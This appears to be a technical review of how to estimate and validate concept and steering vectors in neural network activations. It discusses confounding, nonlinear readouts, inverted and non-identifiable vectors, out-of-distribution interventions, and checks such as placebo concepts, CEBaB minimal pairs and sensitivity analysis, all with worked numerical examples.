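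The other requirement can fail even when there is no confounding. In the earlier case where legal subject matter adds (1, 3) and each cell has 25 texts, the difference in means is already correct at (2, 0). Making it perpendicular to the legal direction changes it to (1.8, −0.6), so steering with it would make texts less legal. The correction deletes a component that the two concepts really share. Beards and moustaches probably share one too, since both are facial hair. Erogullari and colleagues let the user penalise some pairs of concepts more than others, which helps if the user knows which overlaps are real. Weighting doesn't require this judgement, because it only adds vectors together, and it gives (2, 0) whether or not the concepts share a component.

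A related mistake is to assume that predictions are unconfounded if they are uncorrelated with the confounder. In *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) consider a network that predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans. If social factors lead men to misuse alcohol more often than women, the network will predict more misuse for any brain that looks male. A common fix is to subtract the part of the predictions that sex explains. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that this does not generally remove the bias.

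For example, let the outcome be Y = X + Z, where X = Z + U and Z and U are independent, each with variance 1. A model fitted on X alone estimates X's effect as 1.5 instead of 1. Subtracting what Z explains from the prediction 1.5X leaves 1.5U, which is uncorrelated with Z but still 50% too large. The subtraction also removes the part of X's true effect that comes from Z. Pfeuffer and colleagues instead add the confounder as a variable in the network's last layer, which is regression adjustment.

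Weighting or regression is therefore preferable to projection when the confounder has labels and overlap holds. Projection is mainly useful when either condition fails. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* suggests removing the directions of the output labels from a vector meant to capture reasoning, as an alternative to balancing the classes or writing counterfactual examples. If confounding is complete, the result depends entirely on the assumption that reasoning has no component along those directions. For example, if every formal text were about law and no casual text were, removing (0, 3) would change a difference in means of (2, 3) to (2, 0), but we could not tell from those texts whether (0, 3) was the right direction to remove. Counterfactual examples would let us check, because they would supply the missing combinations, such as casual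 texts about law.

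## When a shift in representation predicts a change in model output

Researchers often want a concept vector because they hope to predict what the concept does to a model's output. This is straightforward if the readout is linear, i.e. h(φ) = β·φ + b for fixed weights β and a constant b. The average of a linear function is the function of the average, so

E[h(φ) | do(C=1)] − E[h(φ) | do(C=0)] = β·v,

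where v is the interventional concept vector. The left-hand side is the CaCE of Goyal and colleagues. The equation is exact for effects of any size, and it holds even if the concept affects different texts differently. In the version of the running example with an interaction, v is (2, 2), and an output equal to the second coordinate rises by 2 on average. The rise is 4 in legal texts and 0 in the others.

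A confounded vector can predict the change in one output perfectly and the change in another very badly. In the original running example, suppose the readout returns only the second coordinate, so that β = (0, 1). The true effect of tone on the output is (0, 1)·(2, 0) = 0, but the difference in means predicts (0, 1)·(2, 1.8) = 1.8. If the readout returned the first coordinate instead, the difference in means would correctly predict 2.

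Language models have one nearly linear readout, in which the score of each possible next token (its logit) is a dot product with the final normalised vector. Probabilities are not linear in that vector. When φ comes from an earlier layer, the readout includes all the remaining layers, which are far from linear.

### Curved readouts

Suppose the output is the square of the first coordinate. If we ignore noise, rewriting a casual text in a formal tone moves that coordinate from 0 to 2, so the output rises from 0 to 4. Other calculations that use the same correct vector give different answers.

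| Calculation | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Rewrite a casual text in a formal tone | 2² − 0² = 4 |
| Multiply the gradient at the casual text by v | (0, 0)·(2, 0) = 0 |
| Multiply the gradient at the formal text by v | (4, 0)·(2, 0) = 8 |
| Add v to a text that is already formal | 4² − 2² = 12 |

The gradient describes only the effect of a tiny step from the starting point, and the curve is flat at the casual text, so a TCAV score computed on casual texts would be 0. Averaging the gradient along the straight line from φ to φ + v and taking the dot product with v gives the correct change in output, here (2, 0)·(2, 0) = 4. This works for any smooth readout, provided that φ + v is the representation the text would have if someone rewrote it.

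With a curved readout, the effect also depends on how much the representations vary around their averages. Suppose the noise in the first coordinate has variance 1 for casual texts and 0.5 for formal ones. The average output is then 0 + 1 = 1 for casual texts and 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 for formal ones, so the effect is 3.5, although v is still (2, 0). This number can't be calculated from v alone, so the researcher has to run the readout on the texts themselves and average the outputs.

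Probabilities are the nonlinear readout that matters most in practice. Adding 2 to the log-odds of a formal greeting raises its probability to 88% if it starts at 50%, but only to 7% if it starts at 1%.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* separates the reasons why the same vector can have a large effect in one context and a small one in another. For a small step along v, the total probability of the tokens that express a concept changes by approximately

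σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv).

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations, so Jv is the change in the logits from the step v. The vector r has a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. Capacity, σ(Jv), measures how strongly the step affects the logits in general. Responsiveness, σ(r), is small when the concept's tokens are very unlikely or already almost certain. Alignment, the correlation between Jv and r, is high when the step raises the logits of the concept's tokens relative to the others.

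For example, suppose the next token is "sincerely" with probability 0.2, "cheers" with 0.3 and "the" with 0.5, and the step changes their logits by 1, −1 and 0. If only "sincerely" counts as formal, capacity is 0.7, responsiveness is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 and alignment is 0.79. Their product, 0.22, is the predicted rise in the probability of "sincerely". The actual rise is 0.27, because this step is too large for the approximation to be exact.

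The researchers computed difference-in-means vectors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added them to activations in 16,000 passages of web text. They compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. The effect on the concept's probability was 84% smaller when capacity was low and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, adding the concept's own vector could make the concept less likely. Part of this result follows from the formula, which multiplies the factors, so one small factor makes the predicted effect small. But the formula is exact only for tiny steps, and the experiment shows that it also separated strong from weak effects for steps large enough to steer the model.

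In the experiments, the output in the median case was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the dimensions. The relevant directions also varied greatly with context. For most models, the directions that best promoted the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine below 0.2. A direction taken from another context had at most 40% of the local direction's alignment. A vector that correctly describes the average effect of formal writing on the activations may therefore have little effect on the next token in a particular sentence.

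Restricting a linear classifier to the 128 most sensitive directions improved its median steering score by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, but lowered its accuracy at detecting the concept from 93.8% to 90.4%. The restriction is useful for steering but not for measuring the concept's effect on the activations, because part of that effect may not affect the output.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared 36 datasets of 250 prompt pairs each, and found that steering with a single vector was more effective when the activation differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions. Such agreement does not rule out confounding. If the concept is formality, for example, the formal version in every pair might also be longer.

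### Vectors that detect a concept and suppress it

A vector that detects a concept can suppress that concept when added to the activations, because detection depends on how the concept changes the activations, while the effect of adding the vector depends on how later layers use them. Suppose that parts A and B of a network both rise by 2 when a text is formal, and that the network's tendency to continue formally is 3B − A. A formal text raises this tendency by 6 − 2 = 4, but adding 2 to A alone lowers it by 2, even though A detects formality perfectly.

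Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found vectors in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B that detect a concept but reduce its expression when added. They computed difference-in-means vectors from the outputs of single attention heads for five concepts, including refusal, truthfulness and wealth-seeking. They kept heads that detected the concept well, steered each one separately at more than 40 strengths, and discarded strengths that degraded the answers. For each model and concept, they selected three vectors that worked as expected and three that had the opposite effect, then tested all 90 on new questions. One wealth-seeking vector in Qwen ranked an example with the concept above one without it 97% of the time, yet the model's wealth-seeking score fell steadily as they added more of the vector. Because they searched for inverted vectors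 and kept a fixed number, their results show that such vectors exist but not how common they are.

They also found a way to recognise the inverted vectors without generating text. Steering one head changes the activations of later heads, each of which has its own concept vector. Adding a regular vector usually moved the later heads' activations along their concept vectors, and an inverted one usually moved them the other way. The sign of the average movement classified 81% of the 90 vectors correctly.

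Torop and colleagues used their test to repair Inference-Time Intervention, a method that steers the heads that best detect a concept. They reversed the vectors that the test identified as inverted, and results improved in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. Gemma's truthfulness score was 0.71 without steering. The original method left the score at 0.71 when steering was meant to raise it, and raised it to 0.75 when steering was meant to lower it. After the reversals, the scores were 0.82 and 0.65. These results are stronger evidence of a practical problem than the hand-picked vectors, because the original method selected its heads without regard to inversion.

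An inverted vector can still correctly estimate how the concept changes its head. Reversing the vector improves steering but makes it an incorrect description of that change. A researcher who needs both steering and an accurate description should therefore report the estimated vector with its original sign and treat the steering sign as a separate result.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a milder mismatch in three models. They varied the direction gradually between a covariance-adjusted discriminant and the difference in means, and compared how well each direction steered at a fixed level of side effects. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for detection.

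### Different vectors with the same effect

Even when steering works as intended, many different vectors can have the same effect on the output. With a linear readout with weights β, adding any u for which β·u = 0 to the steering vector leaves the effect unchanged. For example, if the output is the first coordinate of the representation, steering by (2, 0), (2, 1.8) or (2, −50) raises it by 2.

*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) extends this argument to language models. Near a given activation, steering along v with strength α changes the logits by about αJv. If Jv₀ = 0, adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves this approximate change the same. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the network is differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts vary enough to reveal differences in the trait, and that steering can affect the output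 at all. They do not assume that the trait is free of confounding.

These assumptions do not guarantee that a suitable v₀ exists. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activation coordinates and many more possible tokens, so its logits could in principle respond to a change in any direction. The same v₀ would also have to work for every prompt, although J varies between prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that J has a low rank in practice. They report that activations from 200 prompts varied appreciably along only 57 to 63 directions in Llama, and along 116 to 139 of 2,048 in a Qwen model. But 200 prompts could not have revealed more than 200 directions, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not shown that the directions in which activations vary are the same as the directions that affect the output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* provides better support by finding a small number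 of sensitive directions, though only for approximate equality within one context.

They computed steering vectors from contrasting prompts for traits such as formality and politeness. They then added a random vector at right angles to each one, generated text with the original and altered vectors, and scored the text for the trait. Most score differences were small, but those for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations.

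The logits changed much more than the scores. For formality in Llama, steering with v moved the logits by a distance of 119, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 64. In Qwen, these distances were 44 and 41. If the perpendicular vector had no effect on the output, the second distance would be 0. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing v with a random vector moved the logits further, by 137 in Llama. But the replacement both removes the effect of v and adds the effect of the random vector. If those two effects are at right angles, and the random vector's effect is also 64, the distance should be √(119² + 64²) ≈ 135. The perpendicular vector therefore seems to have behaved like any other random vector.

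The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the theorem's: a score for one trait cannot distinguish between many different vectors, but the full set of logits often can. This is still enough to show that a vector can steer one trait successfully without being the concept's own vector.

Venkatesh and Kurapath list four conditions, each of which could make a vector identifiable up to its scale:

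- The traits are statistically independent and not normally distributed, and the activations are a linear mixture of them plus noise.
- The vector has few nonzero coordinates, and the researcher observes its effect on enough different outputs.
- The researcher observes the trait in several settings, where misleading correlations change but the trait's own effect stays the same.
- The vectors at successive layers are related in a way that the researcher knows or can estimate.

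They did not test whether any of these works in practice. Independence fails in the running example because tone and subject are correlated. Data from several settings would help. For example, if 70% of the formal texts and 30% of the casual texts in a second collection were legal, its difference in means would be (2, 1.2), which matches the earlier (2, 1.8) only in the first coordinate.

Non-identifiability is a problem for vectors defined by their effect on the output. The interventional concept vector avoids this problem because it is defined in terms of activations, which researchers can record directly.

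### Activations that no text produces

A steering experiment can also mislead by creating activations that never occur naturally. In the noise-free running example, the first coordinate is always 0 or 2. Suppose the readout contains a unit that returns the first coordinate minus 3 when that difference is positive, and 0 otherwise. Adding (2, 0) to a formal text's activation raises the first coordinate to 4, so the unit returns 1. This changes the output, but through a unit that no text activates without steering.

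Adding (2, 0) to a casual legal text is safer than adding the difference in means. It moves the text from (0, 3) to (2, 3), where formal legal texts are, while the difference in means moves it to (2, 4.8), where there are no texts. If there is an interaction, even the correct average vector, (2, 2), moves the text to (2, 5), but formal legal texts are at (2, 7).

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a small constructed network in which adding a difference in means produces the expected answer, but through a unit that no natural input activates. Inputs of class A have activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B have (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference in means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network's answer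 changes to A only because this activates the unit. Moving the altered activations to the nearest mixture of the two class A vectors turns the unit off, and the answer is no longer A.

They also found that common interventions on real language models, including differences in means, moved activations outside their natural distribution. This is harmless if later layers ignore the unnatural part. Otherwise, someone who claims to have found the model's usual mechanism should care which unit produced the answer, though someone who only wants to control the answer may not. Grant and colleagues add that an intervention that looks safe in one context can change the answer in another, so testing it on a few prompts is not enough.

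In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to find out how to detect such cases. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but some interventions activated them, and switching them off showed which interventions had relied on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, distance from natural activations was a misleading warning sign, because the interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the others by two common measures.

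In a better test, Liu and Chen limited each unit in later layers to its natural range and measured how much of the effect disappeared. In the unmodified models, at most 0.2% of successful interventions with a difference in means depended on out-of-range units, even though they used strengths of up to five times the original vector. This is reassuring for differences in means on their simple grammatical tasks. However, when they checked the test on planted pathways, it caught 80 to 94% of cases in which individual units left their natural range and at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of values was unnatural.

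Methods that search for a direction with the desired effect are at greater risk. Distributed alignment search, for example, trains a direction so that swapping activations along it changes the answer as intended. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed individual units out of range, 81 to 100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. A difference in means is at less risk because it is not optimized to change the output.

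### Separating concept and non-concept components

Instead of adding a fixed vector to an activation, one can swap only the part that represents the concept. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) split each activation into a concept component, which lies in a small subspace, and a non-concept component at right angles to it. In the running example, the correct split assigns the first coordinate to tone and the second to everything else.

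Testing the split by checking whether the non-concept component still contains information about the concept is misleading when the concept is correlated with other information. In Guerner and colleagues' example, "goes" always appears in the singular and "walk" always in the plural, so knowing the verb reveals its number. Even a perfect split would fail this test, and the only way to pass is to erase the verb's identity as well. They therefore recombine the components, pairing each concept component with non-concept components from unrelated contexts as if the two were independent. They then apply four criteria.

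| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Erasure | The non-concept component contains no information about the concept |
| Encapsulation | The concept component contains all the information about the concept |
| Containment | The concept component contains no other information about the next word |
| Stability | The non-concept component keeps all other information about the next word |

To set the concept to a chosen value, they keep a context's non-concept component, insert concept components from contexts that have the value, and average the resulting output probabilities. Averaging outputs instead of activations accounts for outputs that depend nonlinearly on the activations. For example, if the output is the square of the first coordinate, replacing casual texts' first coordinates with those of formal texts raises the average output by 4, or by 3.5 if formal texts vary less, as in the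 earlier example. This measures a direct effect, because the non-concept component stays fixed. The method also depends on the later layers producing sensible outputs from recombined activations, some of which no text would produce.

Guerner and colleagues found the subspaces with LEACE, an existing method for removing a concept from activations. For singular and plural verbs in GPT-2 large and Llama 2, LEACE erased 78% and 76% of the information about number, but the concept component alone preserved only 52% and 55% of it. Even so, when the researchers set the number to singular or plural, both models favoured the chosen verb form almost as often as they had originally favoured the correct one. The method failed for grammatical gender in a French model.

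They also tested the intervention on CEBaB, which uses edited restaurant reviews to measure how a sentiment classifier's output changes. For a BERT classifier with five sentiment levels, the intervention reduced LEACE's error in estimating the direction of that change from 0.77 to 0.58, compared with 0.63 for the best method in the original benchmark. For GPT-2, the error was 0.99 with the intervention and 1.00 without it, compared with 0.59 for the best original method.

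## Checking an estimated vector

Researchers often judge a concept vector by how accurately it classifies new examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested this practice by training vectors without any examples of the concept. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, they first trained a linear classifier on an image network's activations for 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then took 50 pictures that this classifier had wrongly flagged as containing the object, and trained a second classifier to separate them from ordinary pictures without the object. The second classifier still detected the object with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the first and 50% for guessing.

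The two classifiers' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary vectors rely heavily on whatever accompanies the object, such as the grass around horses. But some of the similarity comes from how the false positives were selected. They are pictures that score highly along the first vector, so a vector trained on them would point partly in the same direction even if the first vector measured only the object.

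The other metrics are better evidence because they don't depend on this selection. One is accuracy after replacing each test picture's background with a random picture that lacks the object. Another is the share of the positive evidence for the object that comes from inside its outline.

| Vector | Accuracy | Accuracy with new backgrounds | Evidence from inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 83% | 55% | 16% |
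| Difference in means | 80% | 54% | 14% |
| Trained to match object outlines | 63% | 59% | 23% |

With new backgrounds, the classifier and the difference in means did little better than guessing. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which may explain part of the drop, but the vector trained on outlines lost only four points. More data did not make the difference in means more accurate, because an average keeps any property that most of the examples share.

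A further metric measures how little a vector's score changes when the researchers flip a picture, remove its colour, add noise or replace its background. Even a useless vector can do well on this metric. The difference in means scored 0.91 out of 1 for new backgrounds, but a random direction in a space of 10,000 dimensions would score about 0.99, because it is nearly perpendicular to any change.

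For text, the equivalent of a new background is an example that breaks the correlation. In the running example, the vector (2, 1.8) sorts the texts by subject, so it misclassifies exactly the 20 texts that are formal and non-legal or casual and legal. Ignoring noise, the vector (2, 0) classifies all 20 correctly.

Ordinary accuracy reveals little about an estimated vector, so a researcher needs other checks. A sensible order is to check that the weights worked as intended, then that the vector is stable, and only then that it measures what it is meant to measure.

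### Balance after weighting

The first check compares the weighted average of each recorded confounder between the two groups. A remaining gap matters more when the confounder has a larger effect on the features, so no single cut-off suits every confounder. A gap of 10 percentage points in legal subject matter shifts the vector by 0.3, while the same gap in a property that hardly affects the activations is harmless.

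Two groups of texts can match on each confounder separately but differ in how the confounders combine. Suppose half the formal texts are long and legal and the other half are short and non-legal, while half the casual texts are short and legal and the other half are long and non-legal. Both groups are then half legal and half long. But if long legal texts add 1 to a third coordinate, the vector still has an error of 0.5 in that coordinate. The researcher should also compare the groups on important combinations of confounders.

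A balance check can't detect an unrecorded confounder. It also can't show whether a property should be adjusted for, since weights can balance a mediator just as well as a confounder.

### Stability under resampling

To measure how much the estimated vector varies by chance, the researcher can resample the texts with replacement many times, recomputing the weights and the vector each time. Texts that come from the same original are not independent, so they must be resampled as a group.

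Resampling would not expose the error in the running example. The second coordinate of the difference in means has a standard error of about 0.31, so a 95% interval would run from about 1.2 to 2.4, well above the correct value of 0.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured the stability of steering vectors on 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and attitudes. For each dataset, it compared vectors from random subsets with the vector from all 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. These figures overstate stability because each subset is part of the 500 pairs it is compared with. If the variance falls as 1/N, a cosine of 0.95 between the 150-pair and 500-pair vectors implies only about 0.86 between vectors from two separate samples of 150 pairs.

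Ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 on most datasets when the prompts began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour and the researcher recorded the activations before any answer. With this setup, every pair in a dataset probably contains much the same difference between two instructions, which makes the vector stable whether or not it represents the behaviour.

### Agreement between independent datasets

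Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from the same questions using seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction, or five worked examples. For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Among the three types without an answer, the range was 0.32 to 0.44, although two of these types gave very stable vectors.

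Vectors of all seven types steered about equally well on average, and a behaviour that was easy to steer with one type was usually easy to steer with the others. The correlation across datasets was above 0.8 for many pairs of types. As the non-identifiability argument suggests, similar steering results are therefore not evidence that two vectors are the same.

Agreement between datasets is informative only if they differ in the suspected confounder. The second collection in the previous section, where the correlation was weaker, had a difference in means of (2, 1.2). Its cosine with (2, 1.8) is 0.98, even though both vectors are more than 30 degrees from the correct one. A collection with the correlation reversed, 20% and 80%, would give (2, −1.8), which would obviously conflict with (2, 1.8). Even then, the two collections could share some other confounder.

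### Held-out minimal pairs and CEBaB

Minimal pairs offer a nearly experimental standard for checking a vector, provided the researcher did not use them to build it. CEBaB, a benchmark by Abraham and colleagues, contains 15,089 texts, made up of 2,299 real restaurant reviews and edited versions of them. Each edit changes what the review expresses about one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or not mentioned, and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter".

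Five people labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of cases, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the goal of the edit. When two people made the same edit to the same review, the star ratings of the two versions usually differed by at most one. A classifier trained to identify which of the ten most active workers wrote a text was right 14% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual habits therefore had little detectable effect on the texts, though this test could not detect habits that all the editors shared.

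The researcher finds an aspect's effect on a sentiment classifier by running the classifier on both versions and subtracting the outputs. These effects can differ from the effects on human ratings. Changing service from negative to positive raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but raised a BERT classifier's predicted rating by 1.42. For food, the two effects were close, at 1.84 for people and 1.90 for the classifier.

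Abraham and colleagues then tested how well explanation methods could predict the measured effects without using the edited pairs. Each effect is a vector of changes in the five class probabilities. In the table, a direction error of 0 is perfect, and random guesses score 1. The size error is the difference in length between the predicted and measured vectors, and the total error is the distance between them.

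| Method | How it predicts the effect | Direction error | Size error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate counterfactual | Compares the review with another that has the desired aspect labels | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | Fits a regression of the output on all four aspects | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | Removes directions that predict the aspect | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Conditional expectation | Subtracts average outputs for two values of the aspect | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
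| CausaLM | Retrains the model to lose the aspect | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | Takes the sensitivity along a concept vector | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides the prediction among the concepts | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random guess | | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Simply finding a similar review beat most of the specialised methods.

TCAV's poor result is partly due to the test. CEBaB includes changes from negative to positive and from positive to negative, which have roughly opposite effects, but TCAV did not receive the direction of the change. A method that gives the same answer for both will be right about one and wrong about the other, so its direction error averages about 1 even if its concept vector is perfect.

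The conditional expectation is the difference in means applied to outputs, and the S-Learner adjusts for the other three aspects. The S-Learner had lower errors on all three measures, as it did for the other three models on the five-star task. This is some evidence that adjustment helps on real text, but it is not conclusive, because the S-Learner also adapts its prediction to each review, and its advantage in direction disappeared when the classifier had only two classes.

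### Newer benchmarks

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) also used CEBaB, this time with methods that could learn from edited reviews, and chose the S-Learner as the strongest baseline. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023), Gat, Calderon and colleagues had a language model rewrite each review while holding the confounding aspects fixed. These rewrites predicted the measured effects better than matching with existing reviews, though matching was up to 1,000 times faster. Averaging over several matches or rewrites improved every method they tested.

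In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking on a benchmark that does not rely on human editors. They wrote equations for how concepts influence one another in job applications, descriptions of symptoms, and interviews with nurses about workplace violence. GPT-4o turned each set of concept values into a text, following a fixed template and author profile. To create a counterfactual, they changed one concept, used the equations to update the concepts that depend on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and profile.

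The best method on this benchmark matched each text with a similar one, using a model trained on the prediction task to measure similarity. Its average error was 0.34, compared with 0.55 for rewriting by a language model. Matching also ranked the effects of different changes correctly 74% of the time, compared with 49% for rewriting, which is about what guessing would achieve.

Toker and colleagues argue that CEBaB scores methods on how well they imitate human editors instead of how well they measure causal effects. But the two benchmarks partly measure different effects. CEBaB's editors left the other aspects alone, so it measures something close to a direct effect. In LIBERTy, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and work experience, by amounts set only by the benchmark's equations. A language model that rewrites the application can't infer these amounts. Its failure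 is good evidence against using rewrites to estimate a total effect when the causal process is unknown, but weak evidence against using careful edits to check a direct effect.

Both benchmarks score effects on outputs, but researchers can use the same kind of pair to check a vector in activation space. They average φ(x′) − φ(x) over the pairs and compare the result with the estimated vector in angle and length. With few pairs, noise in this average lowers the cosine even for a correct vector. If the averages over two halves of the pairs have a cosine of 0.60 with each other, the true vector would have a cosine of only about 0.87 with the average over all the pairs, so that is about the best score to expect from an estimate.

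### Placebo concepts

A placebo concept is a label that cannot affect the features, such as the archive folder where someone stored the text. If the same procedure produces a sizeable vector for the placebo, something other than the placebo must be responsible. The best placebo is correlated with the suspected confounder, because its vector will then include the confounder's effect if the adjustment fails.

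Randomly shuffling the concept labels also creates a placebo, but it breaks the labels' link with the confounder. This placebo therefore shows how large a vector chance alone can produce, but it cannot detect confounding. In either case, the researcher should keep the placebo vector's original length, because rescaling would make a tiny chance difference look like a real effect.

Passing the placebo test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a hidden confounder unrelated to the placebo will distort the concept vector but leave the placebo vector at zero.

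### Random directions and unreliable steering

If the researcher plans to steer with the vector, it should affect the output more than random vectors of the same length do. This test can be easy to pass. If the output depends only on a subspace with 1% of the dimensions of activation space, a random vector typically has only about a tenth of its length in that subspace. A stricter test compares the vector with differences between the average activations of random groups of texts, rescaled to the same length, because these differences lie along directions in which activations vary. A vector meant to represent formality could still pass both tests while representing legal subject matter, if legal texts tend to be formal.

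The same comparison is useful for individual prompts. Braun and colleagues steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on the 36 datasets and recorded how much the target answer gained relative to the alternative. Steering moved the answer the wrong way for about a third of the prompts, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. A direction with no consistent effect would move about half the prompts the wrong way, so the vectors with the highest shares did no better than such a direction.

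They identified two properties of the training data that predict these failures. The first is the agreement among pairs, mentioned in the previous section, which they measure as the average cosine between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. The second is how well the two groups separate along the line through their means. To measure this, they project the activations onto that line and divide the distance between the means by the typical spread within a group.

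*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports significant rank correlations between both predictors and three measures of steering success, including the share of prompts on which steering had the opposite of its intended effect. With 36 datasets, a rank correlation of about 0.33 is enough to be significant at the 5% level.

The pair differences agreed only weakly in direction. On average, they were about twice as long as the steering vector for the datasets that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. The steering vector's length divided by the average length of the differences equals their average cosine with the steering vector, weighted by length. This cosine was therefore about 0.5 for the easiest datasets and below 0.25 for the hardest.

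The same study interprets low agreement as a sign that no single direction represents the behaviour, but question format could also explain it. Suppose the pair differences are (2, 6) when the target answer is "A" and (2, −6) when it is "B". If the letters are balanced, the average is (2, 0), which is correct, but each pair's cosine with it is only 0.32. Consistent with this explanation, agreement was higher when the prompts contained instructions and no answer. However, vectors from those prompts did not steer better, so choosing prompts with higher agreement is not enough to make steering reliable.

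Separation can also be misleading. The study found that even the hard-to-steer datasets separated completely along a direction chosen by linear discriminant analysis. But with 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, some direction will almost always separate any two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers should therefore measure separation on examples they did not use to find the direction. Separation does not detect confounding either, since the difference in means separates the running example's groups slightly better than the correct vector does.

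### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Gat and colleagues prove that for any explanation method based only on observed data, a hidden confounder could make the method rank two effects in the wrong order. Their definition of an explanation method covers any function of the observed data, which would include propensity weighting. But the proof sets no limit on the confounder's strength, so it shows that an error is possible, not that it is likely. A sensitivity analysis can estimate how strong the confounder would have to be to cause one.

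If effects add, a hidden confounder shifts the vector by its own effect on the features multiplied by the difference in its frequency between the weighted groups. If this shift has length b, the true vector lies within a distance b of the estimate v, and its direction differs from that of v by at most arcsin(b/‖v‖). The shift from omitting a measured confounder can suggest how large b might be. In the running example, leaving subject out of the adjustment moves the vector by 1.8, compared with a length of 2 for the corrected vector.

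| Hidden confounder's strength, relative to subject | Shift b | Largest possible error in direction |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.45 | 13° |
| One half | 0.9 | 27° |
| Equal | 1.8 | 64° |
| 1.11 times or more | 2 or more | No limit |

A hidden confounder slightly stronger than subject could thus account for the entire estimated effect of tone. Whether one exists depends on how people wrote and selected the texts, and the calculation cannot determine this. With many measured confounders, the researcher can leave each out in turn and use the largest shift as the scale. The comparison is reassuring only if the researcher has good reason to think the strongest confounders are among those measured.

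### Checking the running example

Suppose a library stores the 100 texts in two folders. It puts 80% of the legal texts and 20% of the others in folder A, regardless of tone, and the rest in folder B. The model never receives the folder names, so the true effect of the folder on the features is (0, 0).

| Check | Difference in means | Weighted by subject |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated vector for tone | (2, 1.8) | (2, 0) |
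| Legal share of formal and casual texts | 80% and 20% | 50% and 50% |
| Effective sample size of each group | 50 | 32 |
| Standard error from noise, per coordinate | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Placebo vector for folder A | (0.72, 1.8) | (0, 0) |

In folder A, 40 texts are legal and 34 are formal, compared with 10 and 16 in folder B. Without weights, the placebo vector is therefore (2 × 18/50, 3 × 30/50) = (0.72, 1.8). It is 72% as long as the estimated vector for tone, although the folder has no effect. Weighting gives both folders the same mix of subjects and tones, so the placebo vector is zero apart from noise.

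The corrected vector could pass all these checks and still be wrong. In the earlier example where academics wrote more of the formal texts than of the casual ones, the weighted vector was (2, 0, 0.2) instead of (2, 0, 0). Yet subject would be balanced, and the placebo vector would be zero if the library ignored authorship when assigning the folders.

Minimal pairs would give (2, 0, 0) on average, because both versions of a text have the same original author. But with 50 pairs, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.32 in each coordinate, so an error of 0.2 would go unnoticed. Detecting it at two standard errors would take about ten times as many texts and pairs.
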